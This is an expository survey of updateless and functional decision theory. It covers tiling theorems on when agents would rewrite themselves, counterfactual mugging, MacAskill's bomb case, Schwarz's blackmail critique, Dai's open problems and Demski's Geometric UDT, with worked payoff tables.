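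Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none, and by policy fairness the two have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 compares all policies, including the effective one, so the self-modifying policy can't have strictly higher expected utility than every alternative.

A CDT agent can't use this argument at 7am, before a predictor's 8am scan. Taking one box without rewriting itself would be just as good as rewriting itself to do so, but the agent knows it won't follow that policy, because at noon it will judge the boxes afresh and take both. A UDT 1.1 agent ranks policies the same way at 7am and at noon, so it doesn't need to guard against changing its mind later.

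The theorem allows ties, so a UDT 1.1 agent might rewrite itself if the result were equally good by its prior. If the act of rewriting lowered utility even slightly, the agent would leave its program unchanged. Policy fairness also excludes one of the most common reasons for changing a program, making it run faster or use less electricity, because those gains depend on how the program works and not only on what it does.

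### When the later choice is still unknown

Demski and his co-authors find the theorem for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying because the agent settles its whole policy in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed what they called the Vingean principle, that a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. People can trust a chess program to beat them without foreseeing its moves, and an agent should be able to trust its later self in a similar way.

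UDT 1.0 suits this principle better, but it sometimes has good reason to rewrite itself. In the red and green button problem, an agent that expects to press red on the other occasion presses red on this one too, and gets $5. Suppose that on the first occasion it can also press green and rewrite itself to press green the second time. Doing so gets it $10, so it rewrites itself. A theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such problems.

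One way is to assume policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged on its own, must look at least as good as the action the agent would take. The button problem violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse than pressing red. The original greenhouse problem satisfies it, because no other policy is as good as the program's own.

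If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did, for some observation. By fairness, its effective policy would be as good as its actual one. By coordination, the effective policy's action for that observation would look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But the effective policy's action involves no self-modification, so the agent can't have strictly preferred to modify itself.

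Demski and his co-authors object to their own result because the agent's trust in itself rests only on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not on any knowledge of how it makes them.

### An agent that reasons about its own procedure

Their next theorem replaces policy fairness and policy coordination with five narrower assumptions. To see what these do, suppose the greenhouse program decides in the morning whether to water the plants and in the evening whether to open the roof. It keeps no record of the morning. The expected utilities are:

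| | Open the roof in the evening | Close the roof in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the morning | 8 | 6 |
| Don't water | 5 | 4 |

In the morning, the program could water the plants and also rewrite itself to open the roof, which is worth 8. The theorem requires the following:

- Limited self-modification: a rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't insert a further rewrite. The program can fix what it does this evening but not what it does all week.
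- Fine-grained fairness: rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite when the agent would have taken the forced action anyway. Rewriting itself to open the roof is worth no more than opening it unforced.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will later do whatever UDT 1.0 rates best, although it needn't know what that is.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best pair of actions. Opening the roof passes this test, while pressing red fails it.
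- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best pair" as it would from that action if it knew which one it was.

The proof compares the rewrite with the best action that leaves the program alone:

1. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as some pair made up of an ordinary action now and the forced action later.
2. No pair is worth more than the best pair, which here is watering and opening, at 8.
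3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least 8 from its best current action if the later action is whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, that later action is also the one that will look best on its own.
5. The agent knows that it will take the action that looks best on its own, so it expects at least 8 from watering without any rewrite.

The rewrite is therefore never strictly better. The agent reaches this conclusion from what it knows about how it chooses, without predicting its evening choice, as the Vingean principle requires.

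The argument depends heavily on faith in joint argmax. Suppose that in the morning the program thinks there is a 25% chance that its evening calculation will favour closing the roof. By its present estimates, watering without a rewrite is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5. It would then rather water and rewrite itself to force the roof open, which is worth 8. It will leave itself unchanged only if it expects that, if the evening calculation favours closing, closing will be better than it now appears.

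Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. An appendix gives a variant with a simpler form of faith, but the variant's coordination assumption requires that learning one of the agent's other actions never changes which action is best in the current situation. Dai's copying game violates this requirement, because copy 2 should answer B if copy 1 answers A, and vice versa.

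An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption. An agent's preference for rewriting its program can't exceed the shortfall in its faith, which is 0.5 in the greenhouse example. The manuscript then argues that the average shortfall shrinks to zero for an agent that learns from repeated choices. The most general version of this argument requires that the agent keep trying every pair of actions and that each pair's average reward stay the same. The second condition rules out the cases people wanted UDT for, in which predictors respond to the agent's policy, as when drivers learn to cut in front of careful cars.

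### Which changes and which agents the theorems leave out

The limit of one changed response per rewrite is severe. Demski and his co-authors think it could be much looser, but doubt it could be removed entirely for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent could never find out whether permanently changing infinitely many of its responses was a good idea, because at any given time it would have seen only some of the consequences.

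The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own expectations. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework that permits this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

The largest gap concerns bounded agents, whose early beliefs about mathematics are a poor basis for lasting commitments. Demski and his co-authors want a bounded agent to act as if it had updated on the results of its thinking whenever that is advantageous, just as an ideal agent sometimes acts as if it had updated on trial flips of a biased coin. The agent's policy would then need entries for the results of its thinking as well as for its observations. They propose one entry for each complete set of beliefs the agent might come to hold.

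A sentence that lists all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has given a probability so far, so the agent has no useful beliefs about what it will come to believe. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat addresses this by requiring today's probability to equal the average of tomorrow's possible ones. If the agent is equally likely to end up giving a claim 0.9 or 0.3, it must give it 0.6 now. This condition isn't enough, because an agent could meet it by being certain that its beliefs will never change.

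Demski and his co-authors suggest further conditions and conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of them will lead to a tiling theorem. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited, unpublished result for agents based on logical induction. Diffractor's objection to planning for the results of calculations would still apply to this approach.

### Functional decision theory in asymmetric games

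A 2025 post by the pseudonymous jackmastermind, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, presents a game in which coordination fails for FDT. Somebody copies a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy learns that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate, and they can't communicate. The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position:

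| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

An FDT agent that learns it is the guard chooses the output of its decision function for the observation "guard". The output for "inmate" doesn't depend on this choice, since a function can give different answers to different inputs. The agent therefore treats the inmate's action as fixed, and defecting is better by 2 or by 4. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect.

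Before the copying, an agent equally likely to get either role would value always cooperating at 3.5, always defecting at −0.5, and cooperating in only one role at 0.5. An FDT agent that expected the game would therefore want to become a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT agents would want to abandon CDT, and the post makes the same objection to FDT, their own theory.

According to the post, it wouldn't help FDT if both outputs depended on some earlier computation, because FDT sets the output directly and cuts the arrows leading into it, which leaves the earlier computation unchanged. UDT 1.0 instead conditions on its action, so it can cooperate if its prior links the two answers strongly enough.

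A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which would cooperate in both roles. The author accepted this and limited the claim to the version formalized in their paper. The argument still shows that choosing policies matters for tiling, though not that FDT needs replacing. The simple version of FDT fails for much the same reason as UDT 1.0 does with the buttons, and Dai's correction fixes both.

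### Keeping the same values

An agent might also change what it values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) separately models agents that can change their future policy and agents that can change their future utility function. Changing the utility function affects the policy indirectly, because the later agent will pursue different things. The two models have similar consequences, except that certain pitfalls arise only when the agent can change its utility function.

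The greenhouse program illustrates one danger. Suppose it could rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scored 1,000. It would then have no reason to move the roof and might leave it open every night. Its present utility function scores that result at 6 and its current policy at 7, so if it judged by its present utilities, it would decline the change. If it judged the future by the utilities it would have then, it would compare 1,000 with 7 and accept.

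*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent won't modify its utility function if it judges changes by its current utilities and makes only those that bring a strict gain. The concern was that an agent might change its values so that it would be content to deceive itself about the world. The result agrees with earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber on a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its current standards.

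UDT has this protection because it always scores outcomes with one fixed utility function, but theories that don't tile can have it too. A CDT agent that turns itself into son of CDT still wants money as much as before, and it changes its decision theory to get more of it. Evidence that agents will preserve their goals is therefore not evidence that they will preserve their decision theory.

### Work since the 2025 theorems

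Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate with one another. Demski reported in notes on the idea (abramdemski, 2025) that the first informal proof was wrong and that several drafts had to be abandoned. In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski was still trying to narrow down ideas for the next tiling theorem.

*Coherent Care* gives a more general account of when a decision problem is a fair test. Demski treats a problem as a program that can call the agent's decision procedure, once or many times, and use its output, but can't read the procedure's source code. This excludes problems that reward an agent for reasoning in a particular way. The problem must also give the agent accurate beliefs, a condition Demski calls calibration. The smoking lesion problem fails this condition for a CDT agent. Such an agent always smokes, so its smoking can't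 be evidence of whether it has the lesion, even if smoking is evidence of the lesion in other people.

Which theory does best depends on how strictly calibration is defined. Under the looser definition, a predictor may ask what the agent would do on seeing heads even when the coin has landed tails, and UDT gives the best policy for every calibrated problem. Under the stricter definition, the predictor may ask this only of an agent that knows it might be part of a prediction, which gives an updating agent the information it needs to pay the mugger. Demski prefers the looser definition because it seems to cover more problems, but could be persuaded that the two are equally general.

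Even on the looser definition, no single UDT agent does best in every problem. The problem doesn't supply a prior, so the agent has to bring its own, and the right prior differs between problems. EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs, and CDT needs those plus causal information. Demski regards UDT's extra requirement as a drawback, especially for an agent whose concepts change over time, and suggests that such an agent might keep a revisable prior alongside its updated beliefs.

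## Is it rational to pay for gains in worlds known not to be real?

An agent that pays the mugger loses $10, and it knows as it pays that it will get nothing back. Paying might be a mistake even if the agent would choose to leave its own program unchanged.

Defenders of paying argue that it has the highest expected value under the prior, $45, and that the agent would gladly have committed to it before the toss. They add that agents who pay do better on average. If 1,000 agents each met a perfect predictor and half the coins landed heads, payers would make $45,000 in total and refusers nothing. An opponent can accept all this and still ask why it matters to an agent that has already seen heads.

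### Who receives the gains

The opponent's question has less force when the agent that decides also receives the gain. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls such cases "all-upside". For example, an agent that can simulate its predictor will itself end up richer if it ignores what the simulation would show. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because one possible version of the agent pays and another receives the reward.

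A reader objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. An agent that has simulated its predictor and found that the box is empty can't fill it by taking one box, and can only be the kind of agent that never finds an empty box. The mugger's victim, by contrast, exists whatever it decides. Demski agreed, and restated the difference in terms of commitments. The commitment helps whatever the odds in an all-upside case, but is a gamble in a mixed-upside case. If the prior probability of heads were 0.95, for example, a policy of paying the mugger would lose $4.50 on average.

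One could therefore be updateless only in all-upside cases, and Demski notes that some decision theories work this way. Another reader thought that consistency rules this out, because an AI would soon rewrite itself to pay future muggers. Demski replied that an agent uncertain about mathematics may be unable to be fully updateless. If so, the right theory must either achieve consistency another way or do without it.

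### Motives for paying after the toss

Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks what could persuade someone who isn't already a UDT agent to act like one. The answers differ in which agents they can persuade:

| Motive for paying | Does it work without an earlier chance to commit? | Does it cover mathematical facts the agent has always known? |
|---|---|---|
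| The agent made a general commitment earlier | no | no |
| The agent cares about what happens in the tails world | yes | only if it cares about impossible worlds |
| The agent may be the predictor's simulation | yes | unclear |
| The agent rejects every other theory | yes | only if its prior gives weight to impossibilities |

The general commitment is the least troublesome motive, but it can't help an agent whose first experience is the mugger's request.

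Such an agent might pay if it cares about the tails world, believes that this world really exists somewhere, and takes its own choice as evidence of what happens there. An agent that cares only about what its act causes would still refuse. Stastny also finds it nonsensical to care about a world in which the trillionth digit of π is odd once one knows that it is even. A reader suggested an indirect reason to care. An agent that knows the digit can take into account its earlier self, who didn't know it and had reason to consider both possibilities. This reply assumes that the agent should still give weight to its earlier self's view, which an opponent of updatelessness denies.

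An agent that suspects it is a simulation can pay without caring about unreal worlds, but the suspicion is hard to rely on. Fully simulating a powerful agent would take a lot of computation, and a simpler simulation might answer differently. The predictor could also simulate an agent that chooses in the same way but has different goals. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, the simulated one has no reason to win the real one a prize. Some decision theories, when combined with certain rules for judging which situation one is likely to be in, also lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

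Stastny thinks most of the case for UDT comes from distrust of such rules, which updateful theories need. A reader objected that nobody can avoid the underlying question, because anyone who wants to learn which world they are in must judge how likely they would be to exist in each.

### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which the agent stands to lose its life rather than $10. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left holds a bomb if a predictor expected the agent to take Right. The predictor, now long dead, made her prediction by simulating the agent, a method that fails once in 10²⁴ times. The agent can see a bomb in Left, and the predictor wrote a note explaining that she expected it to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

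By the prior, the policies cost:

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × the cost of burning to death

Take Right: $100

If the agent valued its life at a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left would cost it a trillionth of a dollar on average. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. An FDT agent therefore takes Left and burns, while CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and live.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain what the world is like and what each action will bring should take the action with the highest payoff. Some Bayesians would answer that nobody should be certain of any empirical fact. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

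A commenter on the critique asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, the forecast depended only on what the agent does when Left is empty. A UDT agent can then survive by planning to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The case is a problem for UDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

But in that version, an agent that sees a bomb might be the simulation. If its policy is to take Left, the simulated agent always sees a bomb, while the real one sees a bomb once in 10²⁴ times. An agent that sets its probabilities accordingly could take Left to save the real agent $100, and even a CDT agent might do so. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, rejects this defence. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that it is real. And a selfish simulation wouldn't care what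 the real agent pays. Doubting that an unconscious model could predict a person so accurately wouldn't give an agent that is sure it is real a reason to take Left.

Demski argues, without relying on simulations, that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do in that whole process. MacAskill's description includes the process, because it gives the predictor's error rate. Agents who would take Left nearly always find it empty and pay nothing, so taking Left is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem.

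This explains why a UDT agent takes Left, but MacAskill can accept every number in it and still deny that the process matters to someone looking at a bomb. A more recent defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), argues that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem if the agent and predictor depend on the same function. That doesn't settle the bomb case either, since MacAskill stipulates that the predictor ran a simulation and still thinks the agent should take Right.

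The 2026 essay adds a case in which the predictor makes no mistake. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. An FDT agent that was woken cuts off its leg when the thirty years are up, even though it has nothing left to gain by then.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, and many people think the hitchhiker should pay. They could distinguish the two cases by pointing out that the driver did the hitchhiker a service and wants the money, while nobody wants the leg. But if gratitude or fairness is the reason to pay the driver, the hitchhiker case is no longer evidence that people should follow their best policy.

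### Doing well on average

Schwarz makes the general point with a blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone can pay a blackmailer $1 or face ruin. The blackmailer is extremely good at picking victims who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never be in this position again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it should pay, since it is already being blackmailed and neither choice can change that.

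To see how much depends on the way one measures success, let ruin be as bad as losing $1,000,000, and let the blackmailer misjudge one person in a billion:

| | Average loss among everyone with this policy | Loss among those who face the blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | about $1 | $1 |
| Refuse | a tenth of a cent | $1,000,000 |

Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should look at the middle column, and that selfish agents might do better in a world like ours if they followed FDT. To judge whether a choice is rational, he would compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face those problems. He admits he can't prove that this is the better test.

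One of Schwarz's readers answered that an FDT agent could never face a perfect blackmailer, so the case in which it loses is impossible. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer can make mistakes. A user called dxu argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be real or hypothetical, and that refusing makes the second very likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change this. He understood the idea but found no argument that it bears on what is rational.

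Schwarz suggests that successful agents could have different values instead of a different decision theory. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each clone cares equally about both sentences. If the other stays silent, staying silent too reduces the total from ten years to two. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. A CDT agent with these values can therefore stay silent. Similarly, a proud agent might refuse to pay a blackmailer. But an updating agent would pay the mugger only if it cared about the tails world, and such concern is one of Stastny's motives for acting updatelessly.

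MacAskill complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle what it means for FDT to "get the most utility". If it means that following FDT leads to the best life, then whether FDT does so depends on the world, since in some worlds people might burn FDT agents at the stake. Demski answered that for UDT it means the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. MacAskill objected with the example of someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that this person surely should not choose avocado because of their prior.

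Demski replied that UDT doesn't require this. If the prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.7 and the preferred sandwich is worth 1, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever sandwich turns out to taste better has an expected value of 1. So the policy that is best by the prior uses the result of the tasting. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb example, where the best policy requires the agent to do something it knows will kill it.

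MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting can then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can recognise cooperators. As in the dispute over rewarded irrationality, MacAskill can accept that the disposition is valuable without accepting that acting on it is rational.

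### Whose prior?

Even an agent that wants to follow the best policy needs to know which probabilities to use, and it might disagree with the predictor about them. For example, a predictor might ask for $1 and explain that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4. A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed that the agent should consider how the predictor chose this question, instead of pretending not to know the second prime.

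Demski at first objected to using the predictor's beliefs, because an agent has reason to change itself unless it chooses its policy using its own prior. An agent that adopted the predictor's beliefs might give up $10 to gain $1,000,000 in a world it had always thought incredibly unlikely.

The discussion ended closer to agreement. If the predictor searches for complicated false statements and offers prizes if they are true, an agent should never pay, even if it can't tell that any particular statement is false. If the predictor is equally likely to pick true and false statements, paying might be part of a good policy even when the statement is absurd. The agent can use its own prior in both cases, as long as that prior includes beliefs about how predictors choose their questions.

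It is harder to justify binding an agent to a prior that it now thinks was mistaken. An agent that has seen heads can still agree that 0.5 was a sensible probability before the toss, but an agent whose prior gave half its weight to lizards who reward updating may decide that that prior was never sensible. Its earlier self committed because the bet looked good, but the agent now thinks the bet was bad even before any evidence came in.

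Macé and colleagues would let the agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, their original proposal also allowed revision through philosophical reflection on how to set priors, which might even lead the agent to an objective prior, if there is one. Neither reason for revising lets the agent treat heads as certain because it has seen heads. But an agent that would gain from a revision might too easily persuade itself that its old prior was unreasonable. If a predictor expects this, it won't pay out after tails, and the agent loses the benefit of a policy of paying.

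### Dai's doubts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai listed seven open problems, several of which bear on whether to pay, and was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track". Dai also thought philosophers might have taken more interest if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had presented the work as a source of new puzzles instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance.

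Indexical values are preferences that refer to oneself, such as wanting money for me and not just for someone like me. Suppose a selfish person is about to be copied and doesn't know which copy they will be. They would want copy A to give up $10 if this brought copy B $100. After the copying, a selfish copy A would rather keep the $10. A UDT agent avoids this conflict because its utility function scores whole histories of the world without singling out anyone as "me". But humans seem to have indexical values, so UDT's solution leaves out something they care about.

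UDT treats apparent differences in how agents judge where they are likely to find themselves as differences in how much they care about each possible world. Dai wasn't sure that this is correct, or where such preferences would come from. If the prior measures only how much an agent cares about each world, an agent who cares only about the actual world could refuse the mugger without making an error about probabilities.

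Dai also doubted what to conclude from a mixed population. Suppose 99% of agents follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, nobody can tell them apart, and random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs. The UDT agents cooperate and the CDT agents defect:

UDT agent: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

CDT agent: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

The UDT agents would do worse if they all defected, but they still earn less than the agents who exploit them. So whether updateless agents do better on average depends on which agents they are compared with.

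Humans also can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other choices depend on theirs. Dai's remaining problems are races to commit, game theory among UDT agents, and the choice between logical conditionals and counterfactuals. By then, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems.

### Sharing gains between possibilities

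Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) addresses the danger that an agent will sacrifice the actual world for possibilities that its prior favoured. In the motivating example, an AI makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter, because its possible values extend to other worlds. Demski argues that such values are hard to rule out. For example, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and a person who loves puppies might care about what happens in it.

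Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the AI follows the policy that an updateful agent would follow, which gives more control to a hypothesis as the evidence for it grows. Call this fallback π₀. Using the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, the AI chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over the fallback:

∏ₕ [Eₕ(U | π) − Eₕ(U | π₀)]

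Here Eₕ is expected utility according to hypothesis h. The product of two losses is also positive, so the rule must exclude policies that leave any party worse off than the fallback.

For example, let each world have wet land, which can hold rainbows worth 80 or puppies worth 2, and dry land, which can hold rainbows worth 20 or puppies worth 8. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and each values what it likes equally in both worlds:

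| Policy | Value if rainbows matter | Value if puppies matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows everywhere | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Whatever turns out to matter (fallback) | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Rainbows on wet land and puppies on dry land, in both worlds | 160 | 16 | 88 |

Ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere. Geometric UDT shares the land, because sharing produces gains under both hypotheses and the product of those gains is 60 × 6 = 360. The AI still maximises expected utility, but under a different prior. For example, if rainbows had a probability of 0.2, sharing would be worth 44.8 and making rainbows everywhere would be worth 40. Demski calls the original probabilities the honest prior and the adjusted ones the fair prior.

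A reader thought that the AI should simply make rainbows everywhere, since under both hypotheses it doesn't matter which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that people have true values, which they may not be able to state, and that Geometric UDT is better by those values whatever they are. In the example, Geometric UDT is always better than the fallback but not always better than ordinary UDT, because if rainbows matter, rainbows everywhere would be worth 200 instead of 160. The bargain protects people from the worst mistake but reduces expected value, and Demski recognises that the dispute is about whether to accept that trade.

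The method fails when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. They can't both gain, so the product is never above zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer an option over the fallback even if every other hypothesis would gain from it. A very broad prior will contain many such pairs. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition that is very likely to include human values.

Whether Geometric UDT pays the mugger depends on who the parties are. If heads and tails are separate parties that each care only about their own world, the heads party loses $10 by paying, so it blocks the deal. If one party represents a hypothesis that covers both results of the toss, that party gains $45 on average and the agent pays. The programmer therefore has to choose which uncertainties to bargain over, which determines whether the agent pays for gains in a world it knows isn't real.

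### Does an updateless agent need expected utility?

The $45 is an expected utility, and updateless choice weakens one of the arguments for maximising expected utility. Suppose two friends have one concert ticket. They think it equally good for either of them to have it, but they would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. No utility function over who gets the ticket can express this preference, because the value of the toss would be the average of two equal numbers. The preference violates the independence axiom, which requires that a random choice between two equally good options be no better than either option.

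A standard argument for the axiom is that people who violate it will not keep to their plans. If the friends consider only what can still happen after the coin has landed, another toss looks better than handing over the ticket, so they never stop tossing. If they are updateless, they compare whole policies in advance, choose to toss once and abide by the result, and keep to that plan. A comment on *why the focus on expected utility maximisers* goes further and calls utility theory a theoretical mistake that seems obviously correct only to people who haven't considered updatelessness.

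Other arguments for expected utility remain. One of Demski's readers pointed out that a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage applies to policies as well as to single acts. An agent whose preferences among policies meet Savage's conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. But those conditions include a close relative of the independence axiom, which the friends would reject.

An agent can therefore be updateless and still refuse the mugger. For instance, an agent that ranks policies by their worst possible result will refuse, because the worst result is −$10 for paying and $0 for refusing. It would make the same choice before the toss as after heads.
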